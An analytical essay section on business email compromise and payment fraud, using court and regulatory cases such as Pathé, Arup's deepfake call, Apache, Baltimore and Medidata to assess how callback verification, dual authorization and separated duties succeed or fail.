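A callback rule mainly lowers the share of targeted companies that pay. Suppose criminals target 1,000 companies in one year, 5% of them pay $100,000 each, and every victim reports the loss. Reported losses are $5 million. The next year, callbacks halve the success rate to 2.5%, but the criminals target 2,200 companies. Now 55 companies pay, and reported losses rise by 10% to $5.5 million. Callbacks have prevented another $5.5 million in losses, but the rise in the published total makes it look as if defenses are failing.

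Losses can also fall without any improvement in companies' controls. While British invoice losses were falling, losses from purchase, investment, romance and advance fee scams rose by 35% to £437 million. In these scams the victim pays the intended recipient, who turns out to be dishonest. If criminals moved to these scams because they made more money, invoice losses would have fallen even if companies had changed nothing. UK Finance also suggests that payee name checks and warnings during payment are better suited to catching redirected payments, so the controls themselves may have pushed criminals towards these other scams. Annual totals can't separate these explanations or show how much a bank's name check contributed compared with a company's callback.

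Loss reports would be more informative if they recorded which controls each victim had at the time of the fraud. Suppose 94% of comparable companies had a callback rule but only 80% of victims did. Companies with the rule would then have been about a quarter as likely to be defrauded as those without it, though some of that difference might come from other precautions those companies took. One would also need records of individual frauds to know whether employees followed the rule.

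## What case records show about impersonated executives and colleagues

Records of individual frauds sometimes show what an attacker wrote and whether an employee followed the rule that should have stopped the payment. Three records cover executive impersonation in detail: an American regulator's report on nine listed companies, a Dutch court case involving the cinema group Pathé, and police and company statements about the engineering firm Arup. The regulator's investigators read the emails between the companies and the criminals, and the Dutch court heard a dispute over who was to blame. The Arup record is less detailed because it is mostly what the police and the firm chose to tell the press.

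### The outside lawyer in the SEC's cases

The nine companies each lost at least $1 million. Together they lost nearly $100 million and recovered almost none of it. The SEC (2018) investigated whether the companies themselves had broken a law that requires accounting controls to give reasonable assurance that payments follow management's authorization. It took no action against any of them, but published its findings as a warning.

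Some of the nine companies had paid fake suppliers, and the rest had obeyed fake executives. *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*, a summary by Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, describes how the fake executive scheme worked. An employee in the finance department received an email that seemed to come from an executive. The sender gave few details of a foreign transaction, called it urgent and confidential, and told the employee to work with an outside lawyer. The lawyer and the law firm usually existed, but the contact details led to an accomplice, who told the employee where to wire the money. Some emails falsely implied that a government agency was overseeing the transaction, and a few named the SEC.

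The lawyer gave a doubtful employee someone to ask. Any question went to the criminals, just as the dairy assistant's call did.

The typical recipient was a mid-level employee who was not normally involved in such transactions and rarely dealt with the executive. *Stop Payment*, a note from the law firm White & Case (Chabinsky, Rutta and colleagues, 2018), reports that the emails often contained spelling and grammatical errors. In many cases employees asked no questions, even about requests that the SEC called "clearly outside of the employee's domain". One company sent 14 wires over several weeks and lost more than $45 million before a foreign bank raised the alarm.

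All nine companies had rules that should have helped. Sidley (2018), another law firm, quotes the SEC's finding that each required certain levels of authorization for payment requests, management approval for outgoing wires, and verification of changes to supplier data. The SEC also found that some employees got around these rules. One accounting employee, who was supposed to obtain a second authorization, told unqualified subordinates to sign off on the wires. Another misread the company's table of approval limits and thought he had the chief financial officer's authority. In two cases, the chief accounting officer, who might have been expected to catch a junior colleague's mistake, started the payments.

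Lawyers have read these findings differently. Perkins Coie (2018) lists deficient payment procedures among the causes, while in the passage Sidley quotes, the fault lies with staff who didn't understand the existing controls or didn't recognize the signs of fraud. The distinction matters because a company without a rule needs to write one, whereas a company whose employees can talk their subordinates into signing needs software or a bank that rejects the wrong signature.

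In the fake-executive cases, the criminals imitated the executive's email address and didn't need access to the real account, so a stronger login for the executive would not have stopped them. These cases don't fit Perkins Coie's statement that scammers must first break into an executive's or supplier's email account.

### Two directors at Pathé

On March 8, 2018, the head of Pathé's Dutch company received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive of the French parent group. The sender asked only whether the accounting firm KPMG had contacted her that morning. DutchNews' *Internet con men ripped off Pathe NL for €19m in sophisticated fraud* (2018), based on the court documents, reports that she discussed the message with her finance director, replied that nobody had called, and asked for contact details.

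The sender then said that the group was taking over a company in Dubai and needed a confidential payment of €826,521, which it would repay on March 26. The email told her to tell no one, adding, "I and I alone will notify the affected parties in due time." *Details of Pathé Nederland's €19.2M Loss to "CEO-fraud" Revealed* (von Sychowski, 2018) reports that the sender also wanted replies to go only to a "personal" email address. After further exchanges, she forwarded the correspondence to the finance director with the comment "strange don't you think?"

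An invoice arrived the next day, listing the sum as the first 10% of the purchase price and giving the account of a trading company in Dubai. On March 13 the Dutch company sent a second payment of €2,479,563, exactly three times the first. More payments followed, and by March 27 it had paid €19,244,304. That was more than twice the full price implied by the invoice, about €8.3 million.

The two directors ran the Dutch company, and nobody below them was in a good position to refuse, so the remaining check was headquarters in Paris. Security Management, a Dutch trade publication, reports that the directors borrowed part of the money from headquarters, where people began to worry. On March 28, questions from Paris exposed the fraud immediately. A phone call from either director to the real chief executive could presumably have exposed it on March 8, but the demand for secrecy gave them a reason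 not to raise the matter with anyone else in Paris.

Both directors had doubts, but they shared a single source, the sender's emails.

Pathé dismissed both, although outside investigators had found no evidence that either took part in the fraud or knew of it. The finance director, a former KPMG accountant, challenged his dismissal in court. The judges held that he had ignored several warning signs but that Pathé should not have dismissed him on the spot, because professional criminals had deceived him with a sophisticated scheme. They ended his contract from December 1 and awarded him his salary until then.

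The SEC, by contrast, considered the frauds it examined unsophisticated, although they too relied on a senior name and a secret foreign deal. The SEC was asking whether a company's controls should have stopped the fraud, while the Dutch court had to decide whether an employee's mistake justified instant dismissal. Both views can be right, because a deception can be convincing enough to excuse the employee and still be easy to defeat with a telephone call.

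### The video call at Arup

In January 2024 a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected phishing, but dropped his doubts after joining a video conference where the other participants looked and sounded like colleagues he knew, according to the police account in the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam*.

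The colleagues were deepfakes, software-generated video or audio that imitates a real person. The fake finance chief asked for 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, Dezeen reports, and the employee made them. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. The employee learned of the fraud when he raised the transfers with headquarters, and the police received a report on January 29.

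Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan said that everyone on the call except the victim was fake, and that the criminals had based the impersonations on video and audio from YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The police had not seen a fake video conference of this kind in the city before, according to the South China Morning Post. They didn't name the company, but Arup confirmed in May that it was the company involved. Arup told Construction Briefing that it had notified the police in January (*Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam*).

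Unlike many of the employees in the SEC's cases, this one was suspicious from the start. Seeing and hearing people he recognized on a video call reassured him, but the criminals had copied his colleagues' faces and voices, which were public. Recognizing colleagues this way would have been good evidence for most of the history of video calls. The criminals had also both sent the message and arranged the call, so the call could not independently confirm the message.

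The public accounts describe the call in much more detail than Arup's payment controls. They establish that one employee could get 15 transfers made, but not what his payment limit was or whether someone else had to approve them. The case is therefore strong evidence that a video call can mislead a wary employee, but we can learn little from it about two-person approval.

### Which tactics the records support

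Advice on executive impersonation tends to list the same tactics. The three records support some of them better than others.

| Tactic | SEC's fake-executive cases | Pathé | Arup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior name | A company executive | Chief executive of the parent group | Chief financial officer |
| Secrecy | Requests for confidentiality | An order to tell no one | "Confidential transaction" |
| Urgency | Time-sensitive requests | A promised repayment date, but no clear deadline to pay | Unclear |
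| Small first payment | Unclear | About 4% of the eventual total | Unclear |
| Attacker's own channel | Fake outside lawyer | "Personal" email address | Fake video conference |

All three cases involve a senior name, secrecy and a channel the attacker controls. Secrecy helps the attacker by explaining the lack of paperwork and discouraging the employee from asking a colleague who would know better. Only the Pathé case offers evidence that attackers start with a small payment. The criminals may have been testing whether the directors would pay, but the dates and amounts aren't enough to establish that, and the first payment of €826,521 was small only compared with the later ones.

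Explanations of why the employees obeyed are also mostly inference. It seems plausible that a mid-level employee who rarely hears from an executive will be afraid to question one and will not notice that the tone is wrong. The SEC documented who the recipients were, but it had no comparison group of employees who knew the executive well. Pathé's directors also paid, although they were the most senior people in their company.

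### A question for the caller

Unlike the Arup fraud, a 2024 attempt on Ferrari failed. A manager took a call from someone imitating a senior executive's voice. The manager asked a question that only the real executive could answer, and the caller could not answer it.

The manager tested what the caller knew, whereas the Arup employee relied on how the callers looked and sounded. A criminal can copy an executive's voice from a public speech but has no recording of a private conversation. Testing the caller's knowledge works less well when the criminal has read the executive's mail, as the thief in the dairy example had read the account manager's. The employee must also think of a good question while someone who sounds like the boss waits for an answer. Callback verification is easier for the employee, who only has to hang up and dial a number already on file.

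### Authority over passwords

An impostor can ask for account access instead of money. In a complaint filed in 2025, the consumer goods company Clorox alleged that staff at Cognizant, a contractor that ran its help desk, had reset login credentials for someone posing as an employee. Although these are allegations and not court findings, they illustrate that payment rules don't cover the authority to reset credentials.

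Help-desk staff need the power to reset passwords because employees forget them. An impostor who persuades them to reset an employee's password can then log in and use all of that employee's privileges without tricking another deputy. The system will accept the new password as genuine because the help desk issued it.

A company could therefore require two people to approve every wire and still have a single help desk employee give an approver's login to a thief over the phone. If a thief could get the dairy controller's bank login this way, an approval from her account would no longer be evidence that she had seen the payment.

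### Why the records are mostly of successful frauds

The SEC chose to investigate companies that had already lost money. The Pathé emails became public because a dismissed director sued, and Arup's case became public because someone reported a very large theft to the police. If an employee receives the same kind of message and checks with the executive in person, there is usually no record outside the company.

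This makes it impossible to calculate from these cases how often a control works. Suppose criminals send the same false order to 1,000 companies, and 990 employees phone the executive to check while 10 pay. If a regulator hears only about the 10 losses, it won't know that controls worked at the other 990 companies. The cases also can't show that secrecy makes a fraud more likely to succeed, because the 990 failed emails may have demanded secrecy too.

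Chabinsky and colleagues write that the companies could have stopped the frauds with readily available, inexpensive controls. They may be right, but the SEC's report can't establish this, since all nine companies had such controls on paper. The cases do show how controls can fail, for example when an approver signs on a superior's instructions or a suspicious employee seeks reassurance from the person he suspects.

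Some successful frauds will be missing from the records as well. Many of the nine companies learned of their losses only when a foreign bank, the police or an unpaid supplier told them, and several later improved how they reconcile accounts and notify staff of outgoing payments. If a fake executive orders one modest wire for a plausible expense, there is no unpaid supplier to complain, so the company may never find out.

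## What case records show about changed supplier bank details and callbacks

A thief who poses as a supplier is usually impersonating a real one, which eventually complains that it hasn't been paid. Until then, a false account number in the supplier master record redirects the payment for every genuine invoice that falls due, as it would have with Osgood's next invoice. A false invoice, by contrast, has to pass the clerk's three-way match and is paid only once.

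The oil company Apache sent £4.3 million (about $7 million) to criminals within a month of changing a supplier's bank details, according to the US Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016). The criminals needed two phone conversations, an email and a forged letter. False invoices for the same sum would have had to match orders and deliveries of that size.

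### How the dairy could change an account safely

Osgood Plastics may really change banks one day, so Tarn Valley Dairy can't refuse every request to change bank details. A careful procedure would have six steps.

1. **Request.** Anyone can tell the dairy that Osgood has a new account, but only people on a list agreed with Osgood can authorize the change. HWL Ebsworth's *BEC scams*, a law firm's note, also recommends writing the account into the purchase contract, with a clause that allows changes only after personal verification.
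2. **Evidence.** The dairy asks for a signed letter and a bank document. These set out what the sender wants but are weak evidence of who the sender is. In a case before the Federal Court of Australia, an email from a false address came with letters carrying a bank's logo and electronic signatures. The account belonged to an unrelated company that had existed for only a few days.
3. **Call.** An employee phones Osgood on a number the dairy held before the request arrived, and asks for someone on the list. She asks which account Osgood wants the dairy to use, instead of reading out the new number and waiting for a yes. If she doesn't get a clear answer, the change goes no further.
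4. **Entry.** An employee who doesn't process invoices enters the new account. The software gives few people permission to do this.
5. **Record.** The caller writes down the number she dialed, where she found it, who answered and what they said. The accounting system logs who edited the record.
6. **Activation.** A second employee reads the note of the call and checks where the number came from. The new account becomes active after a waiting period, during which the dairy notifies the contacts it already had for Osgood and holds any payment due.

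An honest supplier may get its money a few days late. The work is otherwise modest, because most invoices involve no change of account.

### Apache and the number on the letterhead

In March 2013 an Apache employee in Scotland took a call from a woman who said she represented Petrofac, a supplier to Apache. She asked Apache to change Petrofac's bank details, and the employee told her that this would need a formal request on Petrofac letterhead.

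A week later, accounts payable received an email from an address at petrofacltd.com. Petrofac's real domain was petrofac.com. A signed letter was attached, on what looked like Petrofac's letterhead, with both the old and new account details. An Apache employee called the telephone number on the letterhead and concluded that the request was genuine. A different employee then approved and implemented the change. Within another week, Apache was paying Petrofac's invoices into the criminals' account.

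Apache's staff had refused to act on a phone call, asked for a written request, made a call of their own and involved a second person. But by asking for letterhead, they told the criminals what to forge, and the staff called the number on the forged letter. The old account details were little reassurance either, since suppliers often print them on invoices.

The Fifth Circuit thought a call using the contact details Apache already had would "doubtless" have prevented the change. This is a reasonable inference, but the record contained no depositions and only two very brief statements from Apache employees. The judges also didn't state what Apache's own rules required. The employee may have broken a good callback rule, or followed one that required only a call to confirm.

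### A bad line between Inoteq and Mobius

Calling the right number does not always stop a fraudulent change of bank details. In April 2022, Inoteq, an Australian company, owed A$235,400 to Mobius Group, an electrical contractor. A fraudster got into Mobius's email account and used it on April 28 to tell Inoteq that Mobius's bank details had changed, so there was no false domain for anyone to notice.

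An Inoteq employee phoned Mobius to check whether its bank details had changed. According to *Cyber scammed*, an account of the court's findings by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, Mobius's director answered and said they had not. The line was bad, and the caller couldn't make out the reply. *Liability for bank payment fraud* (Blackmore, 2025) instead describes the person who answered as an accounts contact.

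Inoteq emailed Mobius to ask for proof instead of calling again. Lavan's *Case Note* reports that the fraudster, who was reading the mailbox, replied with a forged letter on HSBC letterhead. Inoteq paid the next day.

The employee had reached someone who knew the correct answer and gave it. Inoteq moved the check from the phone, which the fraudster didn't control, to email, which he did. Blackmore quotes the judge, who found it astonishing that nobody made a second call before paying such a large sum.

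Mobius also missed a chance to catch the fraud. Its director assumed the call was part of Inoteq's routine checks before a large payment, and he didn't know that the caller couldn't hear him. But when a customer asks whether a supplier has changed banks and it hasn't, someone may have told the customer that it had. Inoteq's employee could have made this clearer by saying at the start of the call that an email from Mobius's own address had given a new account. That would have warned Mobius that its mailbox might have been compromised, if the director could hear her.

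### Three frauds in Baltimore

Apache and Inoteq each made a verification call that did not prevent the fraud. The City of Baltimore let thieves change suppliers' bank details in three frauds. The third happened after the city had announced a rule that should have prevented it.

In the first case, an employee processed a form on April 30, 2019, that moved a supplier's payments to an account at another bank. The same form changed the supplier's contact person, according to the Baltimore Office of the Inspector General's *Investigative Report Synopsis* (2020). An employee who later used the new contact to check on the account would presumably have reached the thief or an accomplice. The city sent two payments totaling $62,377.50. The fraud came to light after the supplier complained that it hadn't been paid and the city's finance department insisted that it had. The accounting system's audit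 function had been switched off, so investigators couldn't immediately tell who had edited the record.

The second thief had taken over a supplier's mailbox. On December 21, 2020, the city changed the supplier's bank account at his request and sent a payment the next day. The receiving bank flagged the payment as fraudulent and returned it. Two weeks later, the thief asked the city to use a third bank and supplied a bank letter and a voided check. According to CBS News' *OIG Report* (2022), someone claiming to be the supplier's chief financial officer then telephoned the finance department about the change, and the city paid $376,213.10 into the new account two days after the request.

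Infosecurity Magazine's *Baltimore Conned Out of $375k* notes that staff had accepted this incoming call instead of checking independently. An incoming call shows little except that the caller knows the city's number. The responsible bureau had no list of the people who could sign for each supplier and relied on other city departments for that information. The returned payment was also a strong warning about the person asking for the changes, though it isn't clear whether the employees who handled the next request knew why the bank had returned it.

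After the second fraud, the finance director said that staff now had to verify changes independently with an executive at the supplier, according to The Record's *Scammer steals $1.5 million from Baltimore by spoofing city vendor*. In January 2023 the city moved accounts payable from the finance department to the comptroller's office.

The third fraud began in December 2024 with a form for adding a supplier contact. The thief used the name of a real employee of the supplier, but that employee had no access to the company's finances, and the email address wasn't the company's. A city employee approved the form without contacting the supplier. This gave the thief access to the supplier's account in Workday, the software the city used to manage its suppliers.

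*Employee lapses led to a $1.5 million theft by a cybercrook* (Reutter, 2025) gives the inspector general's account of the approvals. The employee who had accepted the contact form also accepted a forged voided check, which put a new bank account into the system. Two other employees approved bank changes, and neither could later recall seeing a voided check. On February 19, 2025, one of them made the thief's account the active one. The city paid $803,384 into it two days later and about $721,000 more on March 10. The receiving bank flagged the second payment, and the city recovered that money but not the first payment.

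The inspector general found that the satellite network Starlink had made no difference to the thief's access. A deputy comptroller had told a newspaper that the thief used Starlink to get around the city's location controls.

The employees may not have had a rule to follow. The director of accounts payable acknowledged that earlier controls "were not fully institutionalized" before his office moved. Comptroller's staff said that changes made to the old accounting system after the earlier frauds may never have been carried over to Workday. The inspector general found a lack of internal policies on verifying suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Baltimore Loses Over $803,000 to Fraud Involving Vendor Payments*. The rule announced after the second fraud seems to have been lost during a reorganization and a change of software. If Workday had required a completed record of a call before activating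 an account, the rule would have depended less on staff in the new office remembering it.

In the three frauds, the city sent six payments to thieves' accounts, and its own controls stopped none of them. The city got two of the payments back, both because a receiving bank became suspicious.

Baltimore then promised to restrict who could start changes to supplier profiles, and to add more training, daily monitoring, automatic email alerts to suppliers and a 48-hour delay with further review. The delay alone would have achieved little in 2025, since the first payment went out two days after the final change. It helps if somebody uses the time to check whether the change is genuine. The alerts could prompt a supplier to object, but in the third fraud the thief had registered his own contact two months earlier, so an alert sent only to that contact would have gone to him.

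### Contact details the thief could not have written

In all of these cases, the check failed because it relied on something the thief had supplied or could intercept. Companies should therefore verify a change using contact details that the thief could not have supplied. This rules out the number in the request and any number the same person gave in an earlier email. It also rules out emailing the supplier's own address, because a thief who controls the mailbox can answer.

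Calling the number on file, as is usually advised, works only if that number is genuine. A thief can get his own phone number added to the file in December and ask for a new bank account in February, so that the number predates the request but is still his. Companies should therefore check a new phone number, email address or contact person as carefully as a new bank account, using the previous contact details, which they need to keep after a change. If the dairy's employee sees that Osgood's number is only two months old and finds no note of how a colleague verified it, she should call the previous number or the one in the original contract.

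Each set of contact details is therefore only as reliable as the set used to confirm it. A new supplier has no earlier set, so the dairy has to find a number itself, for example by looking up the company's switchboard. Lavan likewise recommends a number from a source independent of the notice. An imitated voice is less useful to a thief when the dairy places the call, because the thief also has to be the one who answers. A callback protects much less against a dishonest employee at the supplier, who may be the person the dairy asks for.

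### Who bears the loss while the supplier is unpaid

Paying a thief doesn't normally settle a debt to a supplier. Inoteq's bank recovered A$43,541, and Mobius sued for the rest of what it was owed. In December 2024 the District Court of Western Australia ordered Inoteq to pay Mobius A$191,859 plus interest, so Inoteq paid that amount twice, once to the thief and once to Mobius.

Inoteq tried to shift the loss to Mobius in several ways. Their contract required Mobius to cover losses arising from the performance of its services, but the court held that securing an email account was not part of those services. The contract also allowed Mobius to change its bank details by written notice, but the fraudster's emails were not notice from Mobius because Mobius had not written them.

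The negligence argument was stronger. Mobius had protected its mailbox with only a password and no second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. The court accepted that this fell short of best practice but still found that Mobius owed Inoteq no duty of care. Inoteq's security expert admitted having no specific knowledge of Mobius's systems, and Inoteq offered no evidence of what better protection would have cost. Inoteq could also have protected itself with another phone call. A Queensland court had reached a similar result in 2013, in a case about a hacked Chinese supplier and its Australian customer.

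South African law also puts the risk on the payer unless the payer took adequate steps to verify the account, according to ITLawCo's *Gripper & Company (Pty) Ltd v Ganedhi Trading Enterprises CC*, which describes a 2024 ruling. After seven years of business with the supplier, the buyer in that case ignored an unexplained change of account and an email domain that didn't quite match the supplier's. A proper callback may therefore protect a buyer from having to pay twice even if the fraud succeeds.

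A hacked supplier should arguably share the loss, since only the supplier can secure its own mailbox. A&O Shearman's *Business email compromise and invoice fraud* argues that the Mobius ruling leaves room for such a duty in cases with different facts, and Blackmore agrees, adding that neither Australian decision binds higher courts. HWL Ebsworth says that courts in the United States and Canada have held hacked businesses liable for failing to secure their systems. Even so, a buyer would be unwise to count on the supplier sharing the loss, because it is much easier to prove that the buyer didn't make a phone call than that better security would have kept a particular hacker out.

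A supplier with a good claim may still wait a long time for its money. When Baltimore's inspector general reported on the second fraud in 2022, more than a year after the payment, the supplier had received $50,000 from its own insurer but had not been paid in full.

### Insurance and the authorized payment

Apache recovered much of the money but put its remaining loss at about £1.5 million and claimed on its crime insurance. The policy covered losses "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer". The insurer, Great American, refused to pay.

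A trial judge sided with Apache because he considered the criminals' email a substantial factor in the loss, despite the phone call and supervisor's approval that followed. The Fifth Circuit reversed. It considered the email incidental because Apache's staff had themselves authorized the transfers to pay invoices the company really owed. The judges reasoned that if an email anywhere in a scheme were enough, computer fraud insurance would cover fraud in general.

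The employees' real authority made them confused deputies, and it was also a reason the insurer didn't have to pay. The ruling has limited force as precedent and concerns one policy's wording, but the judges found that other courts had mostly read similar wording the same way.

Mondaq's *Apache Corporation* mentions the separate endorsements, or additions to a policy, that insurers had widely introduced by 2016 for social engineering fraud, in which a criminal deceives a person into handing over money or information. Such an endorsement can limit cover to cases where staff confirmed the new account through contact details they already held. Apache would have failed this condition because its employee called the number on the letter. Inoteq called a genuine number, but nobody heard the answer, so it would have struggled to show that the new account had been confirmed.

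Such a condition gives companies a reason to make the call and keep a note of it. It also leaves them uninsured for the mistake Apache made, so a company that buys the endorsement to guard against careless staff may find it doesn't cover their mistakes. The exact wording matters, because a clause that requires a callback "procedure" is easier to satisfy than one that requires a completed call for the payment in dispute.

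### How a company could measure its callbacks

Neither these cases nor the treasurers' survey can show how often employees make the call, or how often it exposes a fraud. A company could learn more from its own files. Suppose it changes 200 suppliers' bank accounts in a year and has a complete note of the call for 170 of them, so its staff followed the procedure 85% of the time. Suppose also that it knows of four frauds, three exposed by callbacks and one discovered when an unpaid supplier complained. An auditor would want to check whether the fourth was among the 30 changes without a note, because a skipped call needs a different remedy from a call that reached the thief. Four frauds are too few to give a reliable rate, so insurers or banks would have to combine the records of many companies.

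## What failed payments show about two-person approval and separated duties

Court records of failed payments suggest that a second approver protects a company well against a thief who has stolen one login. A second approver helps much less when the thief has told a convincing lie, because the same lie often reaches both approvers. The second approver may also know no more about the request than the first, whereas in a callback an employee checks the request with the supplier.

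### How the two controls divide the work

A company can have dual authorization without separation of duties, or the reverse. Dual authorization covers only the release of the money, which two people must approve. Separation of duties covers the whole process, from setting up a supplier to reconciling the account, which means comparing the bank statement with the company's own books. Tarn Valley Dairy could divide the work in any of these ways:

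| Task | Dual authorization only | Separated duties only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create or edit a supplier | Clerk | Purchasing assistant | Purchasing assistant |
| Enter an invoice | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| Approve and release the payment | Clerk and controller | Controller | Clerk and controller |
| Reconcile the account | Clerk | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper |

Under dual authorization alone, a dishonest clerk could invent a supplier, list her own bank account as the supplier's and enter a false invoice. The controller might approve the payment if it looked ordinary, and the clerk could then hide the theft when she reconciled the account. With separated duties, the clerk would need the purchasing assistant's help to create the supplier. Clark and Wilson intended separated duties to protect against insiders in this way.

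Either arrangement can catch an honest mistake. If the clerk types $84,000 instead of $48,000, a controller who compares the payment with the invoice will see the error. The bookkeeper may also see it, but only after the payment has been sent.

Under dual authorization, a thief with the clerk's login can't release a payment, because he lacks the controller's login. Separated duties give the same protection only if the bank's website enforces them. If the controller can both enter and release a payment there, a thief with her login can do both without going through the dairy's accounting system.

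A deceived clerk is harder to guard against. The three-way match can expose a fake invoice, but the controller is unlikely to catch a false account number attached to a genuine invoice. The last column of the table shows roughly how the dairy worked when it lost $48,000.

### One stolen login at Choice Escrow

Choice Escrow and Land Title, a company in Missouri, held money for people buying and selling property. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered dual control, under which a payment entered by one employee would wait until another employee logged in with her own password and approved it. Choice declined and signed a waiver, so either of its two authorized employees could send a wire alone.

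The federal appeals court ruling in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (Eighth Circuit, 2014) quotes what the company and its bank wrote when dual control came up again. In November 2009 a Choice director forwarded a warning about phishing and asked whether the bank could limit wires to foreign banks. The bank said it couldn't block only foreign wires and recommended dual control, since a hacker with one employee's details couldn't then send a wire. The director replied that a colleague was often alone in the office and that it would be "really tough unless we all shared pass words". Sharing passwords would have defeated dual control by letting one person give both approvals.

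Some time later, a Choice employee fell for a phishing attack that put a virus on her computer. The virus gave a thief her username and password and let him imitate her computer, which got him past the bank's check for unfamiliar devices. On March 17, 2010, he wired $440,000 to Cyprus.

Dual control would very probably have prevented this theft. The thief had one login and would have needed a second, and the payment would have waited in a queue where a Choice employee could see it. Its memo line read "invoice:equipment", an odd expense for a company that holds deposits on houses. A Choice employee would have had reason to know it was odd, but the bank's staff did not.

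Choice had to bear the loss. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the American rules for business wire transfers, a bank normally bears the loss from a payment its customer didn't authorize. The bank can shift that loss to the customer if it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A procedure that the customer turned down in writing can count too. The court found dual control reasonable for Choice because the two approvals didn't have to happen at the same time and Choice could have authorized more employees. It also revived the bank's claim for its legal fees.

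The rule works differently when a thief deceives employees into sending the money themselves. The company has then authorized the payment, so Article 4A leaves the loss with the company whether or not it has a second approver.

### The arithmetic of a shared mistake

The Eighth Circuit defended dual control partly by arguing that two employees of one company are unlikely to fall for the same scam, since one in every few thousand recipients of a malicious email clicks on the link. The opinion gives no source for that rate. The conclusion also depends on how independent the two employees' mistakes are.

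Suppose each of two approvers misses a fraudulent payment with probability *p*. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². If the mistakes have correlation *r*, the probability is

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The added term is the covariance of the two mistakes, which is *r* times the variance of each, *p*(1 − *p*). One approver's mistake makes the other's no more likely when *r* is 0, and the two always miss the same frauds when *r* is 1.

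The next table shows what happens to 1,000 fraudulent payments if each approver misses 20% of them. The first approver lets 200 through.

| Correlation | Both miss | Frauds paid | Frauds only the second approver stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 | 80 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 | 0 |

At a correlation of 1, the company pays for a second approver and gets no extra protection.

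Even a small correlation matters when mistakes are rare. If we take the court's "few thousand" as 3,000 and the two employees' mistakes are independent, both fall for the scam once in 9 million attempts. A correlation of only 0.1 raises this to about once in 30,000, which is 300 times as often. That is still a tenth of the risk with one employee, so the court's conclusion holds, but the second employee adds much less protection than if the mistakes were independent.

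### One email to three people at Medidata

Medidata, which provides online services for clinical trials, lost money in 2014 through a wire transfer that took three people to send. That summer, the company had told its finance staff about a possible acquisition and asked them to be ready for urgent transactions. *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co.* (S.D.N.Y. 2017) describes what happened next.

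On September 16 an accounts payable employee who handled travel and entertainment expenses received an email that seemed to come from Medidata's president. It displayed his name, email address and photograph. The message said that an acquisition was almost complete and strictly confidential, and that a lawyer would contact her. A man claiming to be the lawyer phoned the same day and asked for a wire transfer.

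She told him she needed an email from the president and approvals from a vice president and the director of revenue. This was the correct procedure, but by explaining it she told the thief whom he still had to deceive. The thief then emailed all three employees in the president's name. He wrote that the president had already spoken to her and that she would file the wire, and he told the other two, "I would need you two to sign off." She entered the payment on the bank's website, the other two approved it, and Medidata sent $4,770,226 to the thief's account.

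The two approvers were unlikely to make independent mistakes, because both had read the same forged email, which appeared to come from the boss of all three employees. The email also said the president had spoken to their colleague, which gave them a reason to trust her part in the payment. When her wire appeared on the bank's website, it matched what the email had led them to expect.

Two days later the supposed lawyer asked for a second wire. The employee entered it and the director of revenue approved it, but the vice president noticed a suspicious address in the email's "Reply To" field. He spoke to the employee, who wrote a new email to the president. The president said he had requested neither payment. A reply to the forged email might have gone to the thief.

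Dual authorization failed on September 16 and worked on September 18, with the same people. The second time, one person refused, and that was enough to stop the payment even though two colleagues had already accepted it. If the employee had been able to send wires alone, Medidata would probably have lost the second payment too.

### Three approvals at Mississippi Silicon

Mississippi Silicon, a manufacturer, had a three-step process for wire transfers over $100,000. In October 2017 its chief financial officer received an email that appeared to come from his contact at a Russian supplier and gave a new account at a Bulgarian bank. The Fifth Circuit's *Mississippi Silicon Holdings, L.L.C. v. Axis Insurance Company* (2021) notes that the email included earlier correspondence between the two companies and came with a letter on the supplier's letterhead.

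Three people at Mississippi Silicon Holdings took part in each of two fraudulent payments. The finance chief started the payment online, a colleague confirmed it on the bank's website, and a third person authorized it when the bank telephoned. (The appeals court calls him the chief operating officer, while the trial court calls him the plant manager.) According to the Northern District of Mississippi's *Mississippi Silicon Holdings, LLC v. Axis Insurance Company* (2020), the company paid $250,030 on October 27 and $775,851.13 on November 17. It learned of the fraud on December 11, when the real supplier called about its unpaid invoices.

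The bank called its own customer, so it could confirm that the customer wanted to make the payment but not that the account belonged to the supplier. The same was true of Barclays's calls to Mrs Philipp. Callback verification would have required a call to the supplier, which none of the three steps included.

The company was also better at dual authorization than at separation of duties. Its finance chief both handled the request for a new account and started the payments to it. A different employee in charge of supplier records might have called the supplier before the account could be used. But the dairy had such an employee and she called the wrong number, so separating the duties would have helped only if the second employee had done her job properly.

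The approvals also affected who paid for the loss. Mississippi Silicon's insurance covered up to $1 million for computer transfer fraud, but only for transfers made without the company's "knowledge or consent". The insurer instead offered $100,000, the limit for social engineering fraud. The Fifth Circuit held that the company had known about the transfers because three employees had authorized them. Under this wording, each additional approval is more evidence that the company knew about the payment, even if every approver was deceived.

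Medidata did better against its insurer, which argued that the emails hadn't directly caused the loss because employees had to act on them. In *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), the Second Circuit rejected this argument because the employees believed they were following a senior colleague's orders, and upheld an award of $5.84 million, including interest. The two policies had different wording, and neither appeal ruling is binding precedent, so a company can't infer from Medidata's success that its own policy would pay.

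### Citibank's mistake without a thief

Approvers can make the same mistake even if nobody is trying to deceive them. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them the loan principal as well. Three people had approved the transaction, and all of them misunderstood which settings in the payment software would keep the principal inside the bank.

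Some lenders returned the money to Citibank and others refused. A trial judge ruled that those who refused could keep $504 million, but an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, two years after the payment, as Bloomberg's *Citigroup Wins Appeal in $500 Million Revlon Transfer Case* (2022) reports.

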